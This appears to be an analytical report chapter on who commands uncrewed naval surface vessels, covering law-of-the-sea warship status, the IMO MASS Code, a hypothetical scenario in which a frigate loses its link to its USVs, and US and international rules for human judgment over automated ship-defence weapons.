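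The squadrons and divisions supply commanding officers. Davidson (2026) describes the arrangement for medium vessels in *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour*. Commander Timothy Boston commands USV Squadron 1 at Port Hueneme, California. Lieutenant Commander Chris Rodman served under him as the first commanding officer of Division 12. The division's sailors operated Ranger and Sea Hunter and supported the sea trials of Defiant, an experimental ship designed to need no crew.

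The commanding officer therefore leads a division, which may run several vessels. The Navy describes the post as an "early command", open to officers who have finished their first tours at sea. Rodman and his counterparts also have to develop the tactics and procedures for using the vessels, so the officer responsible for a USV may have written the rules for its use.

| Role | USV with a carrier group (probable) | Merchant ship with nobody aboard |
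|---|---|---|
| Mission commander | The group's admiral or a warfare commander | The shipping company |
| Answerable officer | The division's commanding officer | The master, at a remote operations centre |
| Operator | Sailors from the division | A remote operator |
| Owner or contractor | The Navy, with the builder's support | The shipowner, sometimes with a separate company running the centre |

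The Navy has not published the arrangement for Seahawk, so the naval column is inferred from how the Navy organises its units. The column may also change. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that the Navy is considering vessels that contractors operate and, in some cases, own. The person at the console would then be a company employee instead of an enlisted sailor, which has legal consequences in wartime.

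### Command by negation

Navies had to direct ships they could not contact long before uncrewed vessels existed. Before Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson told his captains that if they could not see or understand his signals, they could hardly go wrong by placing their ships alongside the enemy's. He had already explained his plan to them, so the order gave them a purpose to follow when they had no instructions.

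Command by negation is the modern form of this. In US Navy doctrine, the officer in tactical command of a group delegates air defence, surface warfare and undersea warfare to separate warfare commanders. Each acts within the senior officer's stated intent and announces actions before taking them. For example, a surface warfare commander who wants a helicopter to inspect a contact says so and sends it without waiting for approval. The senior officer listens and intervenes only to forbid an action. This saves time and lets one officer direct more activity than they could if they had to approve each action.

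Supervising a USV on the loop looks much the same, because the software announces a manoeuvre and carries it out unless somebody objects. One advantage of software over a human subordinate is that it will obey a veto without resenting it or privately disagreeing about the plan.

But both arrangements depend on what a supervisor's silence means. Suppose a vessel announces 100 actions, ten of which its supervisor would forbid. If every announcement reaches an attentive supervisor, none of those ten goes ahead. If one announcement in five reaches nobody in time, the vessel will on average receive no objection to 92 actions, including two that the supervisor would have stopped. If the link is down, all ten go ahead. The vessel cannot tell whether silence means that the supervisor approves or that nobody saw the message. A designer can remove this ambiguity by making the vessel wait for a receipt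 showing that a person has opened the message, but this gives up some of the speed that justified command by negation.

The analogy is weakest on shared intent. A lieutenant ordered to stay ten miles ahead of the carrier knows the purpose is early warning. If the carrier turns back to recover a man from the water, the lieutenant can work out that the old station is now useless. A USV with the same order has only a distance, a bearing and a list of areas to avoid. Engineers can add a rule for a carrier that turns back, but only if they think of it beforehand.

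Officers also have a duty to report doubt. A captain's standing orders usually require the officer of the watch to call in certain situations and whenever they are unsure. Software can report only the kinds of uncertainty its designers built it to measure. A classifier may give a low confidence score for a blurred image, yet label a militia vessel as a fishing boat with high confidence because it looks like one. Designers can partly make up for this by having the software monitor conditions such as wave height and traffic density, and raise an alarm as they approach the limits of what was tested. This works better for unfamiliar weather than for deception.

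Another difference is that the threat of punishment can deter a subordinate but not software. A subordinate who exceeds their orders can lose a command or face a court martial. Knowing this makes them careful, and the senior officer can rely on that care when deciding how much to delegate. Inquiries can hold the people behind the software to account, including the officer who sent the vessel out and the engineer who certified it, but those people made their decisions hours or years before the vessel acted. The senior officer therefore has to rely on test results when deciding how much to delegate to software.

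A commander can use the procedure of command by negation with a USV, but should delegate much less. The commander has to express intent as explicit limits on area, time and type of action, and the USV should need a person's approval for anything outside them.

### Whether a USV can be a warship

The law of the sea also cares who is in command. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and meets three further conditions:

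- it bears the external marks of a warship of its nationality;
- it is under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list;
- it is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

A USV must first count as a ship, a term the convention does not define. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that Article 94 of the convention requires ships to have crews, which makes it hard for an uncrewed craft to qualify. Schmitt and Goddard considered the question unsettled in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*. But *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, finds that none of the treaty definitions requires people aboard and that scholars generally agree a craft can be a ship without them.

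Marks of nationality are easy to paint on a vessel, but the command condition is harder to meet. *From technology to law* accepts that a remote officer can meet it, because no definition of command requires the commander to be on board. The exception is a vessel that makes its own decisions with no human able to intervene. Software cannot hold a commission, so on this view nobody commands such a vessel. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, disagree. In *The Warship's Remote Operator*, they argue that the master of a fully autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints, and that how closely that person supervises it is a question of risk.

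The main dispute is about the word "manned". *From technology to law* concludes from history that the crew must be physically aboard, so a fully uncrewed vessel cannot be a warship. States abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, in 1856, and later required naval crews so that everyone could tell a state's warships from private raiders. Cheema and Sarandinaki draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that if the aim was to put fighting ships under state control and military discipline, sailors at a console in Port Hueneme satisfy it.

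The purpose argument seems stronger to the extent that a uniformed remote crew is under discipline, unlike a privateer's crew. The ordinary meaning of "manned" still favours the other side, because the drafters had never seen a ship without a crew. But Article 29 doesn't specify a location for either the officer or the crew, so it is awkward to read it as letting the officer work remotely but requiring the crew to be aboard.

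Practice does not settle whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations, updated in 2022, allows warships to be commanded and crewed remotely, as does the 2025 Newport Manual on the law of naval warfare. But the Newport Manual treats the explosive, expendable boats of the Black Sea war as weapons. Australia puts uncrewed systems in a broader class of "naval vessels", and Ukraine calls its boats drones or weapons. *From technology to law*, which collects these examples, points out that Article 29 includes no test of whether a vessel is expendable or full of explosives.

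Whether a USV is a warship matters much less in peacetime than in war. Any ship has rights of passage, so a USV needs only to be a ship to have them. Immunity from seizure by other states covers warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. The United States claimed this immunity for a much smaller craft in December 2016, when a Chinese warship seized an underwater drone that worked with the survey ship USNS Bowditch. Washington called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel", according to Schmitt and Goddard, and China returned it about five days later. The quick return avoided a ruling on whether the claim was right.

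In war, warship status carries *belligerent rights*, which include attacking enemy ships, stopping and searching merchant vessels, and enforcing a blockade. A naval auxiliary, such as a supply ship with a civilian master, may support the fighting and is a lawful target, but does not have these rights. If a USV is neither a warship nor an auxiliary, *From technology to law* would class it as a means of warfare, like a naval mine. The state would then have to review it as a new weapon, and the warship that launched it would exercise the belligerent rights. This classification suits a boat that a frigate launches and controls reasonably well, but it fits a vessel like Seahawk poorly, especially if Seahawk carried its own missiles.

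Civilians aboard an uncrewed vessel can complicate the question of who commands it. In 2023 Ranger and Mariner crossed the Pacific with civilian crews who had orders to observe and to interfere only if necessary. Each vessel had a civilian master mariner on the bridge and, according to press reports, a large red button that stopped the ship and returned it to manual control. Cheema and Sarandinaki think this arrangement could make a USV an auxiliary, because it is hard to argue that a distant naval officer has full command when a civilian aboard can overrule that officer. They write that the traditional course would be to commission such a vessel and replace its civilian captain with a naval officer before using it to fight.

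Using contractors to operate USVs remotely raises the same problem. *From technology to law* holds that a vessel run only by civilians or private contractors fails the discipline test, wherever the operators are. A navy that buys USVs as a service could therefore lose its claim that they are warships because of how it contracted for them. Its case would be strongest if uniformed personnel operated the vessels under a named commissioned officer and no civilian could override them, but other states could still reject it.

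### The master of a crewless merchant ship

Merchant shipping now has an agreed but not yet binding answer to who is in charge. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) at its meeting of 13 to 22 May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, a threshold given in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

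A mandatory version is due for adoption by 1 July 2030 and would enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). That timetable may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought it unrealistic and suggested entry into force in 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

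Under the Code, every MASS has a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever the software is doing, and who has the means to intervene. The master may be at a remote operations centre. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. A new master must have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. Two places must never be able to control the ship at once, and displays at the centre and aboard must show which one has control.

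Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that international rules set for seafarers doing the same work. A centre that runs several ships needs a separate minimum crewing document for each, plus a watchkeeping plan that every flag state involved has approved. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval.

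The Code does not limit how many ships one master may have. Cheema and Sarandinaki report that an IMO working group had accepted in 2023 that a master could be responsible for several uncrewed ships at once. Yet under the adopted text, "dedicated human operators, including the master" are expected to be able to take control of a ship in an emergency and keep it until the emergency is over. A master with six ships could not do this for two of them at once, and the clash calculation in the previous section shows how often two might need it. A company can give the second ship to another master, but only if one is free and has time to learn the ship's situation.

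Under the Code, the master must be aboard if anyone else is. The supervisor ashore in the Norwegian three-ship trial could therefore help to run the ships but could not be their master, because all three still had crews. The rule is hard to reconcile with the Code's chapter on rescue, under which a crewless ship is expected to take survivors aboard and give them a way to talk to the centre, because the ship would then be carrying people without a master aboard.

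How much a master may delegate to the operators is still undecided. The committee decided that the Code needed no separate provisions on delegating the master's duties at this stage. For now, each company must set those limits in its own safety procedures, and an operator who makes a mistake may find that the master never specified which actions to avoid.

### A frigate loses its three vessels

The hardest test of any command arrangement is suddenly losing the people at its centre. Shephard raised this issue when the Theodore Roosevelt group deployed, and reported that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's senior officer, had warned that what worked for Ukraine would be much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. The following case is invented, and its times and distances are only examples.

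A frigate is supervising three uncrewed surface vessels at night. One is scouting 20 miles ahead with its radar off, one is towing a sonar nearby, and one is carrying missiles well astern. The nearest other warship is a destroyer 60 miles away. At 02:00 all three uncrewed vessels lose contact with the frigate.

USVs may lose contact with their frigate because an enemy is jamming the link, an aerial has failed or the frigate has sunk. The software aboard the USVs can't determine the cause, so its first response has to suit all three. Each vessel tries its other communication paths, continues to avoid collisions and finishes its current leg, but starts nothing new. At 15 knots, it will travel two and a half nautical miles in the first ten minutes after losing contact.

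When a captain dies on a crewed ship, the next officer aboard assumes command. If the ship controlling an uncrewed vessel sinks, its captain, operators and consoles may all be lost together, so the successor has to be somewhere else. The destroyer's captain may have the authority but no suitable console, while the centre in California may have the consoles but no working satellite link. A usable list of successors therefore includes only places that have the authority, the equipment, the encryption keys and a recent picture of where the vessels are. When four medium USVs crossed the Pacific in 2023, the Navy tested controlling them from Port Hueneme and from another ship, so it has at least practised moving control between sea and shore.

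If the destroyer takes control quickly while the frigate is still afloat, and the frigate's link then recovers, two captains may give the same vessel opposite orders. One solution, which computer engineers use for shared data, is to make authority expire unless its holder renews it. For example, the frigate might renew its authority every minute, with each renewal lasting ten minutes. If the last renewal is at 02:00, the frigate's authority ends at 02:10, and the destroyer may claim the vessels from 02:12. The two-minute gap allows for clocks that disagree. Both crews can tell from their clocks who is in command, even without a working link, so the frigate's crew know that they must now ask the destroyer before giving any order. A shorter renewal period would let the successor take over sooner, but control would also move back and forth whenever the jamming came and went.

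At 02:10 some of the frigate's orders should lapse as well. A sensible rule is that an order lapses if the person who gave it was relying on somebody to watch the result. Orders to approach or follow an unknown vessel or to escort a merchant ship would therefore lapse, as would any permission to fire, which the next section discusses. Orders to avoid collisions, stay out of marked areas and protect the vessel's data would remain in force. The law has a precedent for weapons in the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, which forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The same reasoning extends easily to missile-carrying boats, though the convention was not written for them.

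There is also a legal reason to let the riskier orders lapse. *From technology to law* accepts an uncrewed vessel as under command while a remote operator can supervise it, which nobody can do once the link is lost. On that reasoning, a USV might lose any claim to be under command from 02:00 until 02:12. Cheema and Sarandinaki would hold the people who set its limits and launched it responsible throughout. That is the better rule for a court, but it doesn't help anyone stop the vessel.

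The vessels now need something to do until the destroyer reaches them. The MASS Code calls this a *fallback state*, a condition chosen beforehand that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. The fallback must not make matters worse for other ships or people, and the Code allows a ship to have several. Navies don't have to follow the Code, but they face the same four choices.

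| Fallback | When it suits | Main danger | What the orders must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Short outages in open water | Collision, or capture by an enemy who has time to board | How long to wait, and what to do next |
| Return | A friendly ship or port is within range | Leads the enemy there, or friendly forces mistake it for an attacker | Route, recognition signal and who expects it |
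| Continue | The task is harmless without supervision | The reason for the task may have disappeared | Boundaries and an end time |
| Scuttle | Capture is close and the equipment is secret | Irreversible, and may pollute or leave a hazard to shipping | Who may order it, and where it is forbidden |

Any of these responses becomes a weakness if an enemy learns which one to expect. If the vessels return whenever they lose the link, an enemy can clear them from an area with a jammer. If they hold position, the enemy can use the jammer to keep them there. If they continue, the enemy gains least from jamming, but the vessels act longest on old information. Automatic scuttling would be worst, because the enemy could sink all three without firing. Scuttling should therefore need stronger evidence than a lost link, such as people climbing aboard, and erasing the encryption keys may make it unnecessary.

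A USV would take more than 17 days to cross Caudle's 5,000 miles at 12 knots, so "return" has to mean going to a meeting point that other ships can reach. In this group, the scout could keep searching silently for an hour, then withdraw to that point. The sonar vessel could hold position if the water is clear of traffic. The missile carrier should leave for the meeting point at once with its launcher locked, because it is the vessel an enemy would most like to capture.

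When the destroyer makes contact at 02:12, its captain's first order may be to help survivors rather than continue the mission. If the frigate has sunk, its survivors are in the water and the sonar vessel may be the nearest ship. The captain can send it to the frigate's last position, with instructions to keep its propellers away from swimmers. Building this response into the fallback would be risky, because software that mistook a jammed link for a sinking would needlessly expose a second vessel.

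All this has to be written down before the frigate sails. The USVs need the expiry times and fallbacks in their software, and the destroyer and the shore centre need copies of the orders. Maritime UK, a British industry body, publishes a planning checklist where operators record how they will respond to a lost control signal, lost steering and similar failures. The MASS Code's certificate form has a similar table for the conditions that trigger each fallback and the response. Neither was designed for combat, but a navy could adapt both by adding the successors and expiry times.

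The orders should also cover a frigate that the enemy has boarded, because its console would still have valid keys and its commands would look genuine. The MASS Code asks for a separate way to cut off control from a compromised operations centre. The ship then enters a fallback or passes to another control location, and does not reconnect to the centre until somebody has verified that it is secure. The naval equivalent is to let the destroyer cancel the frigate's keys, although a frigate crew who beat off the boarders would then need the destroyer's help to regain control of their uncrewed vessels.

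## Setting human authority over weapons

When the frigate in the last example lost its link, its uncrewed vessels also lost permission to fire. Since the 1980s, crews defending against missiles have used nearly the opposite rule, which lets the software fire unless a person stops it.

### Automatic fire in ship defence

Two American systems, Aegis and Phalanx, show how this works. Aegis is the combat system of US Navy destroyers, and several allied navies also use it. It connects the ship's main radar to computers and missile launchers, and can defend nearby ships as well as its own. Phalanx is a gun mount that defends a ship in the last moments of an attack, with its own radars and a rapid-firing 20 mm gun with an effective range of roughly 1.5 km.

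An Aegis crew can choose how much the system does. In the most manual setting, operators pick a track, assign a weapon and fire. In an intermediate setting, the software prepares the shot and a person releases the missile. In the automatic setting, the software fires at any track that meets rules the crew entered beforehand, based on conditions such as speed, height, heading and distance. Crews can write several of these rules and activate only some of them.

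Phalanx offers a simpler choice between manual and automatic modes. In manual mode, it finds and tracks a threat, and an operator gives the order to fire. In automatic mode, it runs the whole sequence, including firing, and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. It picks targets by how they move and cannot reliably tell whose they are.

The captain decides which automatic rules the crew may use and in what circumstances. The tactical action officer, who fights the ship when the captain is elsewhere, switches the rules on and off within those limits. Operators at the weapon consoles can order the system to hold fire, and the crew can physically block a launch with a switch. After firing, they can make some missiles miss by cutting off the radar beam that guides them, but they cannot stop rounds already fired from the gun.

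In automatic mode the crew is on the loop, but a person has still chosen the kind of target, the area and the hours, and can change all three.

### The seconds available

Automatic modes exist because a missile flying just above the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. Radar waves bend slightly around the Earth, and a standard approximation allows for this:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

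For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile at 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 700 m/s it takes 39 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. In an invented but not extreme example, the ship needs eight seconds to form a reliable track and two to launch, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away. If the interceptor averages 800 m/s, it needs about six more seconds to fly that far.

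| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 39 s |
| From the horizon to 5 km away | 75 s | 32 s |
| Tracking, launch and interceptor flight | 16 s | 16 s |
| Left for a decision | 59 s | 16 s |

An officer who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve only three within 16 seconds, so if four fast missiles arrive together, the fourth approval comes too late. There is also no time for a second attempt if an interceptor misses. A 700 m/s missile is about two seconds from the ship when it comes within range of Phalanx.

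Raising the radar from 20 m to 30 m adds only six seconds against the faster missile. A USV sailing ten nautical miles ahead, towards the threat, with a radar 10 m above the water, can detect the missile about 41 km from the ship. That adds 19 seconds, more than doubling the time for a decision. The gain disappears if the enemy jams the link or attacks from another direction.

### The American rules

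The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy. It categorizes weapons by the person's role in choosing targets, regardless of the technology they use.

- An *autonomous weapon system* "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once somebody has activated it.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is a type of autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
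- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Aegis in its automatic setting is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A homing missile that an officer fires at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous, even if it guides itself to the target.

All these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A captain who switches on an automatic mode can meet the standard without approving individual shots.

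The directive adds some firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator takes, which the system takes, and how to switch functions off. The services must test weapons against enemies who adapt and check that each weapon is lawful.

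Some autonomous weapons also need a *senior review*. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the services field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress must now be notified of any waiver.

Ship defence is largely exempt from this review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment (*materiel*) rather than people. Another covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vessels. Exempt weapons must still meet the standard of human judgment and pass testing and legal review. The department must also record why it considers each one exempt.

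The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vessels at all, so it would not cover a Seahawk that carried only sensors. If the Navy armed a USV, the need for senior review would depend on how it meant to use the weapon:

| Use of an armed USV | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An officer selects an enemy ship and the USV fires at it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, and a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
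| It shoots down missiles aimed at itself, and a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| It searches an area and attacks enemy ships, and a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| It does the same with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

The first row holds only if the Navy does not intend the weapon to choose targets by itself in any mode. The next two rows depend on a working link. If the supervisor can no longer intervene, the weapon no longer seems to count as operator-supervised, which is another reason for permission to fire to lapse when the link is lost.

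The directive's exemption is also oddly wide for uncrewed vessels, because it isn't limited to time-critical or massed attacks as it is for crewed ships. A missile is plainly materiel, but a speedboat with people aboard is a less clear case. If it counts as materiel, a navy could field, without senior review, a weapon that kills the boat's crew to save an empty vessel. The law of war and the captain's rules of engagement would still apply. But saving an empty vessel is a weaker reason for automatic fire than saving a crew, so a navy would do well to require a person's approval in such cases.

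It is also unclear what counts as a "specific target group". The directive gives a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as an example and rules out a general class, such as one model of aircraft. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one.

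The problem is worse at sea, where boats at 40 knots can travel 13 nautical miles in 20 minutes. After that time, a flotilla that splits up could be anywhere within about 560 square nautical miles, perhaps among fishing boats. The software would then be choosing individual boats, although an officer chose only the flotilla. A prudent order would make the officer's selection expire after a few minutes unless a sensor had followed each boat continuously.

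Just Security also notes that policy can restrict a weapon more than its technology does. Anduril, an American defence company, marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each target. The same drone could operate under either arrangement, so a navy buying one has to ask who can change the setting and whether a software update could change it.

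### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also says the military should not rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for what they order.

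This chapter describes a direction but does not approve any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still determines which weapons need review. Doctrine influences what staffs train for and what they ask industry to build, so the chapter could matter well before anyone fields such a system.

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI. Its text, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), orders an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, an end to "unnecessary barriers", and systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Supervised automatic fire could meet that definition, since the definition doesn't require a person to approve each action.

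By early December 2026, no updated directive was publicly known, so the 2023 text remained the latest public version. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because it also revised the targeting doctrine without telling the public. The law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of a change to the directive within 30 days, but they need not publish the notice. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the department was setting up a new command for autonomous weapons and gave its timetable, but did not mention a revised directive.

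The directive defines weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, and sets out how to approve them. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, though officials have sometimes described it inaccurately. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the United States has authorised an offensive weapon of this kind, but no official statement ruling it out either.

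Senator Ruben Gallego opposed a hasty update, warning in a letter to the defense secretary that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident so that the host country restricts American bases. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law. A Senate bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but it doesn't define what that judgment involves.

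Stricter wording would still need people to enforce it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects, a small sample that included some at an early stage. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. A navy would need that monitoring to learn that an automatic rule no longer suits the waters where its ships use it.

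### Britain, France and the Red Cross

The British Ministry of Defence's policy JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. A related British paper refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context.

Campaigners for a treaty prefer the phrase *meaningful human control* to "appropriate judgment" because they want people to keep some influence over individual attacks, beyond a general decision to use a weapon. Their phrase has no agreed definition either. The British version, which lets context determine how people are involved, could permit much the same automatic defence as the American directive.

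France's defence ethics committee advised in 2021 that the country should give up fully autonomous lethal weapons, including those that could change their own rules for engaging targets. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if people set their limits and commanders remained responsible. A missile-defence system with fixed rules fits the partly autonomous group, whereas an uncrewed surface vessel that learned during a patrol which vessels to attack would count as fully autonomous.

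The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under such a treaty, a crew could probably still lawfully use the Phalanx gun against missiles, with limits on where and when, but could not let it fire automatically at swimmers or people on a raft. A crewed speedboat falls between these cases, and the treaty would need to specify whether the target is the boat or the people in it.

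No such treaty is close. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The forum decides by consensus, so a single state can block a rule.

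### Approving every shot

The best argument for requiring a person to approve each engagement is that people can use facts the software lacks. An officer may know that a friendly helicopter is returning with a broken radio, or that a ceasefire began an hour ago. Approving each engagement separately also limits repeated mistakes. If a faulty rule classifies a certain kind of airliner as a missile, the software will apply it to every airliner of that kind, but an officer may stop after the first odd recommendation.

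Human approval also links each death to a decision that somebody can explain and answer for. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made the moral argument to NOTUS, saying, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The AI company Anthropic, whose tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, clashed with the department partly over this issue. Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

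One reply is that approval can take too long. Against four fast missiles, the officer in the earlier example runs out of time after approving three. A rule that gets a crew killed is hard to defend on moral grounds when the target is a missile. A second reply is that an officer who approves whatever the screen recommends contributes little knowledge or conscience.

Neither reply works for most attacks that a ship begins. A missile fired at a target 200 km away at 300 m/s flies for about 11 minutes, and the crew usually has much longer to plan the shot. Spending a minute of that time checking whether the target is a warship delays the attack very little. The case for approving each shot is therefore stronger when a navy attacks than when a ship is about to be hit.

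### Automatic fire under supervision

Those who favour supervised automatic fire want people to make their judgment earlier, when they have time to think. The captain can spend an hour with the air-defence officer deciding which objects the software may shoot, and can check the list against known air routes. The software then applies that decision to every missile, unaffected by fatigue or panic. This suits missile defence because few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 700 m/s and only a few metres above the sea.

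The argument is weaker for slow missiles. A missile at 300 m/s is about as fast as a fighter aircraft, so speed alone won't distinguish the two. The officer also has 59 seconds instead of 16. A person's judgment is therefore more useful and more practical against slow objects.

Critics also doubt that supervisors can stop a mistake in practice. In the simulated submarine task described earlier, participants were less likely to notice a failure when the software acted for them than when it only gave recommendations. A supervisor of automatic fire has the same problem, with far less time to act. A later section discusses real cases in which ships and missile batteries fired on the wrong target.

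Supervisors may not catch errors in time, so it matters a great deal how long the automatic mode stays on. Suppose a ship tracks 20 friendly or civilian aircraft an hour, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of accidentally meeting the firing conditions. If the crew leaves the mode on for 1,000 hours, they should expect two mistaken engagements. If they use it only for the ten hours when they expect an attack, the expected number falls to 0.02. To get the same result by improving the firing rule alone, its designers would have to make a mistaken engagement 100 times less likely for each aircraft.

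Activating the mode only briefly is also risky because an attack may come while it is off. The captain therefore needs good warning from other sensors and a quick way to switch the mode on. Switching it on after a warning is a more realistic job for a person than detecting a wrong shot in the second before the gun fires.

### Delegating more

The case for giving weapons more autonomy starts with unreliable communications. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that most uncrewed systems still depend on a connection to an operator, which jamming or distance can cut. Staffing is also difficult, since one small attack drone in Ukraine can need three to six people, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A navy that wants hundreds of armed boats cannot find a team for each one, and an enemy whose boats fire without waiting for human approval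 may shoot first.

CSIS recommends that the United States start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, because Russia learns from every engagement. But its account of Russia's progress is inconsistent. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, though Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It gives no figures for how often such weapons hit the targets their users intended. Armies use these drones in large numbers, but that doesn't show how accurately the drones choose targets.

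The Israeli Harpy is a better precedent for narrow delegation. According to Just Security, it could find and attack enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. The weapon can search for a radar's transmissions, a signal that few civilian objects produce. Small boats have no comparable signal to identify them as targets, and the militia vessels mentioned earlier may be surrounded by hundreds of real fishing boats. Just Security also mentions Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, which would have to deal with this kind of traffic.

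Another weakness of the argument from broken links is that a link can fail when new information matters most, such as when the target surrenders or a hospital ship enters the area. A boat that can continue without the link can also continue after its commander has changed their mind. The case for wider delegation is therefore strongest for a military target with a distinctive signature, in a small area with no civilians, for a short time. Radar-hunting drones stationed around a fleet at war might qualify, but an open-ended patrol in a busy strait would not.

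CSIS calls for more autonomy but also proposes extending the rules by widening the term "autonomous weapon system" to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. On a warship, this could cover a program that assigns each incoming missile to the ship that should shoot it down. The extension makes sense because reviewing the launcher reveals little if a computer on another ship makes the important choice. But CSIS would cover any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might also include a route planner or a weather model. A narrower test would be whether the software's output selects the target and whether a person can still change that selection.

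### Judgment with seconds to spare

The difficult case for all these rules is an officer who formally approves each shot but sees only a recommendation. The screen shows a contact labelled as a hostile missile and a suggested interceptor, and the officer has 16 seconds. The officer can't check the recommendation against the label and the threat ranking if all three come from the same radar track, because an error in the track would make them all wrong.

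The value of such an approval also depends on how likely an attack is. An officer might reject half of the wrong recommendations to fire and, because of the rush, 2% of the right ones. During a war, 990 of 1,000 recommendations might be right, and the officer would prevent five mistaken shots and about 20 correct ones. On a tense patrol near a civilian air route, perhaps only 100 of 1,000 would be right, and the same officer would prevent 450 mistaken shots and two correct ones.

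| | War: 990 of 1,000 right | Tense patrol: 100 of 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken shots prevented | 5 | 450 |
| Correct shots rejected | About 20 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, and later sections examine how well people actually judge machine advice, but the example shows why one fixed rule for every situation would be a mistake. Preventing five mistaken shots may still justify rejecting 20 shots at real missiles if each mistake would have destroyed an airliner and a second weapon could stop the missiles. The captain has to weigh these outcomes before the attack because nobody can do it in 16 seconds.

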